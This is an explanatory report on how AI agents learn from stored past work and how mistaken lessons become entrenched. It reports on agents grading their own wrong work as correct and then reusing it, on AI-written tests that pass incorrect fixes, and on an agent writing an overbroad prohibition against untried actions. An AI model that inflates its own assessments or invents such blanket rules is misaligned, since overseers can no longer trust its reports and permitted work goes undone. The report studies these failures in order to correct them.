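# How AI systems can learn from past work and keep what they learn open to correction

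## How an AI system learns from its own work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps. It calls a tool, such as a database or an email program, and uses the result to choose its next step. Since about 2023, researchers have been building agents that also learn from the tasks they finish. Software around the model keeps notes on what happened and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a similar task comes up. Developers call these notes the agent's memory, and as of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM all offer some version of it.

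The model itself doesn't change as the system learns from its work. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that these stay fixed once the developer releases the model. Telling the model that it did a good job doesn't alter them. The system learns through changes to the text that the model reads before it acts. For example, an agent whose instructions include the line "convert the receipt to PDF before submitting the claim" will behave differently from the same agent without it. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* raises the possibility that two companies running the same model could have quite different agents, because each company has its own store of experience.

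### Records, lessons and skills

Memory can hold records, lessons, and skills. A record is the stored account of one finished task, including the request, each action, each result, and the outcome. Papers tend to call this a "trajectory" or "episode". A lesson is a general statement or piece of advice inferred from one or more records. A skill is a lesson written as a procedure or script that the agent can run again.

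*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, illustrates the difference with an agent that handles customer returns. Every return leaves a record. After hundreds of them, the agent might infer a rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement. A script for processing the return would be a skill. The survey calls these episodic, semantic and procedural memory, terms borrowed from psychology, and says that the step from records to rules is poorly supported. That step usually depends on rules that developers write by hand or on summaries that a model produces periodically, and both are fragile and hard to validate. In the returns example, the agent has inferred a company policy from past cases, but the company may not actually have that policy.

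Different kinds of memory can also interfere with each other. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a store in which a week of long tool-use records dominates every search, so that a one-line preference from months earlier ("always target Java 11") stops turning up even though it is still stored. The paper proposes keeping each kind of memory in its own store and linking the stores.

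A developer could instead train the model further on its past work, which would put the lesson into the weights. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out an advantage of written memory, which is that users can read it and edit or remove a harmful lesson. This is much harder with a retrained model. *Learning to Remember* (2026) also counts this as a strength but warns that a procedure tends to be stored without the evidence that justified it. A workflow that succeeded only because of a shortcut that exists in one benchmark can be saved as a general skill.

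### Once round the loop

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's open-source memory system, ALTK-Evolve, in enough detail to follow a single lesson through the full learning cycle. The example comes from watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for business assistants.

An employee asks the agent to file an expense claim for a meal and supplies the receipt as a HEIC image, which the claims tool does not support. The agent tries to submit the claim before converting the file, so it calls the submission tool twice. The job takes 13 steps and about 18.5 seconds. Here the extra call only wastes time, but in finance or insurance a repeated submission can create a duplicate claim.

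The software then stores the record. It can hook into the code library the agent uses to call its model, copy the logs from a monitoring system, or receive the record from the agent when the agent finishes.

Next, a language model reads the record and writes one to three short instructions about what to do differently next time. In IBM's study, the same model that did the task writes them, without a stronger teacher or a human labeller. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 drew 290 lessons from 147 records, and 228 of those lessons came from tasks that had gone well. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from an online shop. If an agent empties a cart by removing the items one at a time, it has succeeded inefficiently, and the lesson is to use the single command that empties the cart. If a checkout fails for lack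 of a payment method and the agent recovers by adding one, the lesson covers what to check when a checkout fails. The lesson from a run without problems is to verify the cart, address and payment method before starting. The system also removes names and other specifics so that the advice can apply to other tasks. In the expense case, the lesson is about converting unsupported receipts in general and doesn't mention the employee or the meal.

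Stored lessons need tidying because most are near-duplicates. Several tasks may each produce a note that a service delivers its results in pages, for example. IBM's software groups similar lessons, has a model merge those that give the same advice, and records how many lessons went into each merged one. This reduced DeepSeek's 290 lessons to 191, of which 144 were each based on a single original lesson. These one-off lessons seem worth keeping. Jayaram and colleagues first tried a summary of twelve rules, which raised task completion on their benchmark by 2.9 percentage points, while the full set of 191 raised it by 9.5.

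When a new task arrives, the software selects relevant lessons. It uses embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together) to compare the new task's description with the tasks that produced the lessons, then takes the closest matches and a core set of lessons with high counts. The details of this step can determine whether memory helps at all. When Fang and colleagues drew lessons from only the three best-matching past tasks, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks, compared with 69.6% without memory. Without the cap, it completed 70.2%, and a stricter similarity threshold increased that to 72.0%. These gaps amount to a few tasks each, so the ranking is uncertain.

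The chosen lessons go into the model's instructions, but the agent may not follow them. Anthropic describes the notes that its coding agent, Claude Code, loads at the start of a session as context, not enforced configuration. In the expense case, the agent followed the lesson when a second employee sent a receipt as a TIFF file. It converted the file to PDF and submitted the claim once, in 10 steps and about 11.4 seconds. The two claims differed, so the timings are not a controlled comparison, but the agent did apply a procedure learned on one file format to another.

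The second claim also leaves a record, and the loop starts again. Unlike the earlier record, this one was made after a lesson had shaped what the agent tried. The agent never submitted the TIFF unconverted, so the record doesn't show what would have happened if it had.

### Where the idea came from

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model write a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it before retrying the same task. Over 12 rounds of retries, its agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) built a library of skills for the game Minecraft. Each skill was a small program, added to the library once another instance of GPT-4 judged that it had worked. Voyager also used a model to choose its own next goals, and it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents used for comparison.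 *ExpeL* carried lessons from one task to another, so its agent needed only one try at a new task. The agent's success rate rose from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia.

### What is in use, and how much it helps

The products of 2026 follow the same basic loop. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model Claude a directory of files, which it checks before starting a task and adds to as it works. To answer a customer service ticket, for instance, Claude lists the directory, opens a file of service guidelines, and then drafts a reply. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and reorganises the memory between jobs. Developers can also roll a memory back to an earlier version, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory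 for Claude Managed Agents*. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a feature of its coding agent, Codex, that carries project conventions and known pitfalls into later work, and advises teams to keep mandatory rules elsewhere. In Microsoft's version, each stored procedure pairs "when to use" with "what to do".

Vendors' figures for the benefit vary widely. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) reports an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks. Anthropic reports that in tests run by Harvey, a company whose agents do legal work, completion rates rose roughly sixfold with dreaming, but this is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

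The most informative measurements come from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday applications and automatically checks whether the agent left them in the right state. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, typically of three variants, and a scenario counts as completed only if the agent completes every variant. IBM reports that ALTK-Evolve raised the share of completed scenarios by 8.9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 on the hardest tasks. Fang and colleagues report larger gains from another configuration with GPT-4.1, from 50.0% to 64.3% overall and from 19.1% to 47.6% on the hardest tier. That tier has only 21 scenarios, so the agent went from completing four of them to completing ten. Results also vary between runs. When Jayaram and colleagues reran identical DeepSeek configurations, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome while the total barely changed, and they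 now treat differences of under about five tasks as noise.

How much an agent gains from memory depends heavily on its model. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 79.8% of tasks to 89.3% with memory. GLM-5, already strong, scored 87.5% with or without it. The much weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% when it received all 199 of its lessons, and to 55.4% when it received a selection of about 29.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites contrary evidence from a benchmark called SkillsBench. Curated skills raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. The survey attributes the drop to wrong or overly specific rules of thumb in the self-generated skills. Part of the contrast with IBM's results probably comes from how the agent finds out whether it succeeded. Jayaram and colleagues labelled each task a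 success or failure using AppWorld's own checker, never the agent's report, but an agent in an ordinary office seldom has such a checker.

### Keeping a wrong lesson, dropping a right one

An AI system that learns from its own work can go wrong by keeping a false lesson or by giving up a true one at the first sign against it.

Jayaram and colleagues encountered a false lesson that many separate lessons supported. It told the agent that when a service delivers results in pages, it should keep fetching them until one held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5. When the first page came back with five items, the agent treated it as the last page and missed the rest. As a result, it failed a task that it had passed without any memory. The software could not detect the error because it counted how often a lesson had come up but had no way to mark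 one as contradicted. The researchers found the fault and reworded the lesson by hand.

An invented example, which this report uses from here on, shows how sensible behaviour can produce such a lesson. An agent prepares a company's weekly sales report. Every Monday it exports the last 90 days of orders from the sales system to compare the week with the quarter. One Monday the export times out. The agent tries again in four shorter pieces, which all go through, and it stores the lesson "exports fail unless the date range is under 30 days". The real cause was a server fault that had cleared by the second attempt. The lesson is false, but it is a fair reading of the record, which shows a long export that failed and short ones that worked, with no sign of the fault. From then on the agent splits every export into pieces and joins them together, and each week it risks losing a day or counting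 one twice.

Now suppose the limit had been real, but an administrator switched it off for one day. A 90-day export succeeds that day, the agent deletes its lesson, and the following Monday the report fails. The agent would have had the same evidence against the lesson as in the server-fault case, a single long export that worked. That export should lead the agent to drop the lesson in the server-fault case but not in this one, and the agent needs more information to tell the two cases apart.

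## How a mistake becomes fixed in what the system has learned

An agent that splits every export is unlikely to see the evidence it needs to correct itself, because it would have to run long exports on several ordinary Mondays, and it has learned to avoid long exports. Entrenchment is the state in which an agent keeps reusing a mistaken lesson and therefore doesn't gather the evidence that would expose it.

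A mistake can become fixed in several ways. Agents tend to copy the records they retrieve, including the wrong ones. They also rate some of their failed work highly and then rely on it. A lesson shapes later records, and the agent may draw the same lesson from them again. An agent that has learned to avoid something also stops finding out what would happen if it tried it. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

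### Agents copy what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on long sequences of tasks. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies the type of attack from features of network traffic. Each agent started with a store of 100 or 180 records and looked up one to four similar ones for each new task. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, now an old, small model, but the driving results followed the same trend with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

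The researchers compared four rules for adding records. One added nothing, one added everything, one let a language model decide, and one, the strict rule, added only work that matched the correct answer. The strict rule stood in for a careful human reviewer.

| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent, accuracy | AgentDriver, success rate | CIC-IoT agent, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
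| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only correct work | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For two of the agents, storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. With the strict rule, EHRAgent was three times as accurate as when it stored everything, and ended up with fewer than half as many records. The choice of rule made little difference to the traffic agent, whose first two rows differ by about three cases out of 1,200.

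Xiong and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output tended to resemble the retrieved output. For EHRAgent, they measured the similarity between outputs with a code plagiarism detector. Similar tasks call for similar answers, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the agent was copying.

Their tests on the driving agent are more convincing. In one, the agent retrieved the same records, but the researchers had replaced its own past paths with the correct ones. It drove better with the corrected records, and the gap widened during the run under the two looser rules but closed under the strict one. Under the looser rules, an error in one record affected the next task, and that task's record was then stored too. In another test, the researchers only added random errors to the starting records, and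 the success rate fell quickly within 500 tasks. Since they changed the records directly, both tests are fairly strong evidence that agents copy errors, at least agents that see whole past records as examples.

The sales agent might therefore keep splitting its exports even if it had never written a lesson. Next Monday's task is nearly identical to last Monday's, and the most similar record in the store shows an export split into four pieces.

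### Good marks for wrong work

When the correct answers that the strict rule needs aren't available, most systems rely on a self-grade, which is a judgment by the agent or a closely related model of whether the work succeeded. Self-grades can be useful. EHRAgent's second-best result came from a rule that stored a record whenever the agent signalled that it had finished the task. But self-grades can do harm when the system uses them to delete records from its memory. When Xiong and colleagues used the model judge to select which of the traffic agent's records to delete based on past results, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

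Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, give a precise account of how self-grades can entrench errors. They attach three numbers to each record: the self-grade r, the true value U (1 if the work was right and 0 if it was wrong), and the number of times n that the agent later reuses the record. The bias of the grade is b = r − U. A system has what they call an Echo Gap if two conditions hold among its wrong records:

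- E[b | U = 0] > 0. On average, the agent grades its wrong work too highly.
- Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0. The more the agent overrates a wrong record, the more it tends to reuse it.

A grader that meets only the first condition gives grades that are too high, but those grades need not affect later work. The second condition lets the grade influence what the agent does next.

There is good evidence for the first condition. Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The procedure for establishing the correct answers differed somewhat between models, so these figures should not be read as a ranking.

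Their Theorem 1 shows how much this generosity increases the influence of wrong records. Here, a record's influence is the probability that the software retrieves it, multiplied by the trust the agent places in it. The theorem compares two stores, each with W wrong and R right records. In the honest store, right records score 1 and wrong ones score 0. In the inflated store, the wrong records score b instead. The wrong records' influence grows by a factor A, the product of a retrieval factor and a trust factor.

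The retrieval factor applies when the software favours records with high scores. The theorem assumes that the chance of retrieving a record with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), where e is the constant 2.718 and T controls how strongly the software favours high scores. A smaller T means a stronger preference. The factor is then

A_ret = e^(b/T) × (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T)),

and it can never exceed e^(b/T).

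Suppose the store has 10 wrong and 90 right records, with T = 0.25 and b = 0.8. Each right record has a weight of e^4, or about 54.6. In the honest store, each wrong record has a weight of 1, so wrong records make up 10 / (10 + 4,914), or about 0.2%, of retrievals. In the inflated store, each wrong record has a weight of e^3.2, or about 24.5, which raises their share to 245 / (245 + 4,914), or about 4.8%. This is roughly 23 times the honest share, close to the ceiling of 24.5. If an agent makes four independent draws per task, its chance of getting at least one wrong record rises from under 1% to about 18%.

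This result is sensitive to T. With T = 1, wrong records would only go from 3.9% to 8.3% of retrievals. Even if the agent gave all its wrong work full marks, those records would make up 10% of retrievals, the same as their share of the store. So in this model, inflated grades remove the protection that honest grades would give, but they never make a wrong record more likely to be retrieved than a right one.

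The trust factor matters even if the software ignores scores when it searches and simply retrieves the most similar tasks. The retrieval factor is then 1. But if the agent can see the grades and relies more on records with good ones, the influence of wrong records still grows, by

A_tr = τ(b) / τ(0),

where τ(Q) is the trust the agent places in a record with score Q. If the agent gives a record with the inflated grade twice the weight of one graded 0, its wrong records have twice the influence. In a system where both factors apply, they multiply, and the 23-fold increase above would become about 47-fold.

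Asadolahi and colleagues looked for the trust effect on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, their agent retrieved records of the four most similar past questions, including the grades it had given its own queries. It had given passing grades to 76% of its wrong queries. The agent erred on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved records contained a wrong query with a passing grade, and on 61% when all four did. The trend held within each of the benchmark's three levels of difficulty. It could still have another cause, because similar questions are often about the same database, and an agent that misunderstands a database will get both the old and the new questions wrong.

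A direct intervention gives better evidence. The researchers lowered the grades of records that looked suspect on simple checks, for example because the query had crashed, and left their text unchanged. Average accuracy over two runs rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, so the grades themselves seem to affect the agent's work. Self-graded memory was of some use even before this change, since the same agent scored 52.4% without memory.

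The further claim that errors compound over time has less support. Theorem 1 compares two fixed stores, so it doesn't cover this. For the growing store, Asadolahi and colleagues built a second model, in which wrong records cause new errors and some of those errors pass grading and enter the store. The model predicts that 45% of the passed records will end up wrong, compared with an observed 42%. They calculate that the figure would have been 28% without feedback, but this assumes an agent that errs on only 32% of questions, the rate with clean retrieval. The agent without memory erred on 47.6%. If the same lenient grader had marked that agent's work, about 43% of the passed answers would have been wrong without any feedback. A lenient grader and hard questions would therefore produce about the observed share of wrong records, whether or not errors compound.

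### Deleted lessons can come back

Suppose a reviewer finds the sales agent's lesson about exports and deletes it. The store still holds months of Monday records, each showing a successful export in four pieces. The next time a model summarises those records, it may well conclude that the agent should split its exports.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction and describe it as a cycle. The agent reads a stored lesson and acts on it, and its actions go into a record. Later the software retrieves that record, perhaps with others, and a model draws a new lesson from them. The new lesson can repeat the old error even if the model never saw the old lesson. Deleting the original lesson doesn't change the records the agent made under its influence or remove other lessons a model has already drawn from them.

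Wang and colleagues split the probability of this happening into three parts. Let q be the chance that the records up for summary include one made with a bad lesson in view, α the chance that the new lesson is then bad as well, and η the chance that the software stores it. The probability that a new bad lesson arrives by this route is q × α × η. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, that is 18% for each round of summarising. If the chance stayed the same and the rounds were independent, the probability of at least one such lesson within ten rounds would be about 86%. A developer can break the cycle by leaving out every affected record, which brings q to zero, or by rejecting every bad lesson, which brings η to zero. Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to discard each lesson after use, but they acknowledge that errors can still pass through the records.

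Wang and colleagues traced each new lesson to its ancestors, the lessons that were in the agent's context when it produced the records behind the new one. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate on test tasks was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the lesson than when it did not. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld's household tasks.

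This association fits the proposed cycle but doesn't prove that one bad lesson caused another. The flagged lessons may be ones that the agent retrieves on hard tasks, which would produce flagged lessons in one round and again in the next without any error passing between them. A lesson needed only three retrievals to qualify for a flag, and the paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group. The flags also measure performance rather than content, so they can't show that the same error came back.

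Wang and colleagues separately tested one link in the cycle, whether bad lessons lead to bad work. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, one correct and one with a wrong rule, and gave them to the model Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 tasks. It completed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The difference between wrong skills and no skills is one task, so the experiment is stronger evidence that good skills help than that bad ones harm. The point about deletion holds logically, and error reproduction is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has yet measured how much of it occurs.

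### Lessons about what to avoid

Each time an agent follows a lesson that recommends an action, it tests the lesson, and if the advice is bad, the agent can often tell from the results. But an agent that obeys a lesson warning against an action doesn't take that action, so it doesn't test the warning.

The sales example is slightly worse than that, because following the lesson produces what looks like support for it. The short exports go through every Monday, so a system that counts successes would gradually raise its confidence that exports need to be short. But short exports would go through with or without a limit, so their success is no evidence either way.

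Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They showed that a learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. As Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, this happens because a learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while one that underrates an option avoids it, so the mistake remains.

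The bias can become large even when failures are rare. Suppose a temporary server fault breaks the 90-day export on one Monday in twenty, and the agent gives up on long exports after the first failure. The chance that it will give up within a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%, even though long exports work 95% of the time.

People show similar patterns. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, describes studies in which people took fewer risks as they gained experience, because the chance of having had a bad result grows over time. It also cites a study in which executives who had worked at firms in financial trouble later borrowed and invested less.

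*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the theory to learners that still choose an option after a bad impression, but less often. These learners can develop the bias too, so an agent that occasionally ignores its notes and runs a long export would still tend to underrate long exports.

Language models can add to the problem by stating a warning too broadly. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar games, includes an example from GemForge, in which players can fuse gems. An agent running on Opus 5 had tried only one fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. Its instructions for a later round prohibited all second- and third-tier fusions, including combinations it had never tried. The agent's score had already levelled off at 83, so it's unclear whether the rule hurt its performance. But an agent that follows such a rule can't find out which of the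 other fusions work.

Denrell and March found that learners are less prone to the hot stove effect if they adapt slowly, adapt imprecisely or remember less reliably, but such learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. For example, if the sales system does have a 30-day limit, an agent that keeps testing long exports will keep hitting that limit.

### Erasing one false belief

Researchers can check whether a particular belief is holding an agent back by removing it and leaving everything else in place. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, did this with agents that had spent 30 hours, with no assigned task, on a simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the agent's context, so the agent kept only what it had written in its files. After thirteen agents running on Claude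 Opus 4.7 had gone through this, the researchers gave them one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen agents whose memory files were empty.

Experience mostly helped. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But they did no better at building a tall tower, and two of them managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

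Some of the agents had recorded things that weren't true. One had noted that the rock could not be placed. It later tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step on its way to the highest point. Agent 7 didn't correct a similar false belief. It had written in its notes that the command for placing a block could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. This kind of lesson prevents its own correction, since an agent that throws its blocks learns nothing about placing them.

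Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief from Agent 7's files, including its general knowledge and its log of past events. They then ran the edited and unedited agents five times each, and the edited agent scored significantly higher on the tallest-tower task. Both agents used the same model and had otherwise identical notes, so this is the most direct evidence available that a single false belief in memory can hold an agent back.

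The researchers used the same method to erase correct lessons, which hurt one agent's performance and had mixed effects on the other's. Agent 2 knew how to make extra blocks by throwing the rock hard, and without that knowledge its average fell from six towers to two. Agent 1 had found that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it while jumping. Without that knowledge, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point. But it got more objects up there in total, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

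Each of these tests lasted an hour, so they don't show whether Agent 7 would have formed the same belief again. The researchers had also built the island, so they could tell from the agent's notes which of its beliefs were false. A company using such an agent wouldn't have that advantage.

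## What counts as outside evidence

A company that wants to correct its sales agent has to find out whether exports really need to be short, and rereading the agent's notes won't settle that. It needs outside evidence, which is information that bears on whether a lesson is right and doesn't share the lesson's source of error.

The record behind the sales agent's lesson doesn't show the server fault. Anyone who reads that record, including a better model, lacks the same fact and will probably reach the same conclusion. The server's error log can also be wrong, for instance if a line is missing, but the agent's ignorance of the fault doesn't affect what the log contains.

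### What a second approval is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a second opinion adds. It is easiest to use with odds. A lesson that is 80% likely to be right has odds of 4 to 1, and

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | lesson right) / P(evidence | lesson wrong).

Suppose a grader approves 90% of right lessons and 40% of wrong ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a lesson is right by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, which raises them from 4 to 9, or a probability of 90%. If a second grader has the same rates and errs independently, its approval multiplies the odds by 2.25 again, to 20.25, or about 95%. But if the second grader makes the same errors as the first, it approves everything the first one approved. Its approval then multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 90% however many such approvals the developer collects.

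Most graders used as a second check fall somewhere in between, and their usefulness depends on how they treat lessons the first grader has already passed. If the second grader approves 95% of the right lessons in that group and 80% of the wrong ones, its approval only raises the probability that a lesson is right from 90% to about 91%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli calculates the effective number of independent votes among k judges as

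n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, that is about 2.2 votes, and no number of extra judges with the same overlap could raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences, but differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall.

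### The Error-Independence Assumption

Asadolahi and colleagues turn the requirement into a condition that a developer can check. As before, r is the agent's grade for its own work, U is the true value, and b = r − U is the bias behind the Echo Gap. A verifier, meaning any second check, gives the same record a score V, with an error of ν = V − U. The verifier meets the Error-Independence Assumption if both of these hold:

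- |Corr(ν, b)| < τ_dec. The verifier's errors have little correlation with the bias of the self-grades.
- Corr(V, U) > τ_tru. The verifier's scores follow the truth.

The two τs are cut-offs that the developer chooses. A verifier can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, its errors can be unrelated to the bias even if its scores are barely correlated with the true values. To measure either correlation, the developer needs a sample of records with known true values.

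Asadolahi and colleagues argue that the assumption is necessary for correcting inflated grades. Suppose the software moves each grade a fraction α of the way towards the verifier's score. Split the verifier's error into a part that copies the bias and a remainder, ν = βb + η, where η is uncorrelated with b. After the correction, the variance of the bias is

Var(b′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² Var(b) + α² Var(η).

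If β = 1, the verifier copies the bias in full. The first term then equals Var(b) whatever α is, and the correction can only add noise. If β is below 1, the most variance that the correction can remove is

(1 − β)² Var(b)² / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η)).

With Var(b) = 1 and Var(η) = 0.25, a verifier can remove 80% of the variance if β = 0, 50% if β = 0.5, and about 4% if β = 0.9. So "necessary" is slightly too strong, because the proof rules out only verifiers with β of 1 or more. Below that, partial overlap removes just part of the benefit.

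The error correlation can also mislead. The two independent graders in the odds example would show a correlation of 0.25, because a grader can only err by scoring a wrong lesson too high or a right one too low. A developer gets a clearer answer by looking only at wrong lessons and checking whether the second grader passes the same ones as the first.

Asadolahi and colleagues tried several verifiers on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had given and graded itself:

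| Verifier | Correlation of scores with the truth | Correlation of errors with the self-grade's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Same model as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Three GPT-5.4 models, averaged | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Check against retrieved documents | 0.76 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.4, a stronger model from another company, gave scores that matched the truth more closely than the smaller judges' scores did. But it still tended to make errors on the answers that Haiku had overrated, probably because different models often rate the same falsehoods as plausible. Using its scores to correct the grades raised their correlation with the truth from 0.22 to 0.32, while the document check raised it to 0.81. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right 21% of the time, partly because only 15 of the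 144 answers that Haiku had approved were right.

The comparison is uneven because the document check could look things up, while the judges relied on memory. It is good evidence that new information helps more than a better reader of the old information, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would have done with a search tool.

### A small gain from simple checks

For much of an agent's work, no document contains the answer. Asadolahi and colleagues built LUCID, the method behind the lowered grades in the previous section, for the database queries in BIRD. It lowers a record's grade if the query crashes, times out, gives different results on identical runs, or returns nothing for a question that expects an answer. It also lowers the grade if the query filters on a name that doesn't occur in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the name from another record. These checks depend on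 how the query behaves rather than on the model's own assessment of it, so their errors should be largely independent of the self-grade's.

LUCID misses many wrong queries, but 90% of the records it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all records. Suppose lowering the grade of a wrong record has benefit g, and lowering the grade of a right one does harm h. Lowering the grades of all flagged records then does more good than harm if the share of them that are wrong exceeds h / (g + h), which is one half when g and h are equal.

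As a result, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, or about 44 more correct answers on the 1,534 questions. Accuracy without memory was 52.4%. The rise is an average of two runs, which gained 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 points (2.1 to 5.6).

Errors in BIRD's answer key are another reason for caution. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) audited 498 of BIRD's questions and found errors in 52.8% of them. Correcting a separate sample of 100 questions raised one agent's score from 62% to 81%. LUCID and the self-graded agent were scored against the same answer key, so many of the errors may cancel out, but a difference of 2.9 points is small compared with errors on this scale.

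### Looking at the result and running tests

A developer can get evidence about a lesson from the observed state of the world, tests, official documentation, a person, a different model, or the agent's own reflection, and it is sensible to use them in that order. The first three take little effort to consult and don't rely on a model's opinion. People often know more but have little time. Models, especially the agent itself, are the most likely to share the lesson's errors.

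Read-back means checking the state of the world after an action instead of trusting the reply that the action was accepted. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) explains why the reply isn't enough. A request can time out after the server has carried it out, and an agent that treats the timeout as a failure and retries will do the job twice. A batch of changes can also return a success code even though only some of them went through.

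Read-back can also mislead. Some databases take time to show a change, so a check made too soon finds the old state. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore let a check return true, false or "unknown", and their software repeats an action only when the check shows that it didn't happen. The check also has to cover everything the action should have done, since an invoice may exist but have the wrong amount. In simulated tasks, their method reduced duplicate actions without much change in the success rate.

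The tools an agent uses to observe the world also make mistakes. *RSure-Agent* (2026) examined agents that analyse satellite and aerial images on three benchmarks. In 22.7% to 41.3% of cases, a tool gave a wrong observation without reporting a problem, and at least 82% of those errors carried into the agent's later work.

For the sales agent, the state of the world is the exported file. The agent can use the file to check whether an order is missing or counted twice, but not to find out why an export failed a month ago. It can learn more from a test, because it can set up the situation it wants to know about, such as a 90-day export on an ordinary Monday.

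The best measurements of how tests mislead come from software repair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of whether a fix that passes its tests is correct. In one of them, AI systems generated both the fixes and the tests. Of the 229 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed, 50 failed other tests that the researchers had held back, as did 58 of the 176 by GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the cause isn't specific to them. A generated test can rest on the same misreading of the task as the fix. Passing a test is also weaker evidence that the work is right once the test has guided the work. After the models revised their code in response to the test results, the share of passing fixes that failed the held-back tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

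Human developers' tests also have gaps. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, by adding cases the originals had missed. Wu and colleagues report that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed. But stricter tests can also reject good work. An inspection of the first version had found that in 53 of 500 tasks, the new tests depended on some peculiarity of the reference solution. The testing software can fail too. In one early repair system for the programming language PHP, the repaired interpreter helped judge its own tests.

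### Documentation and people

The sales agent can't tell from a successful 90-day export whether an administrator has lifted a limit for the day. It might be able to find out from the sales system's documentation, because the documentation describes the rule and not just one outcome.

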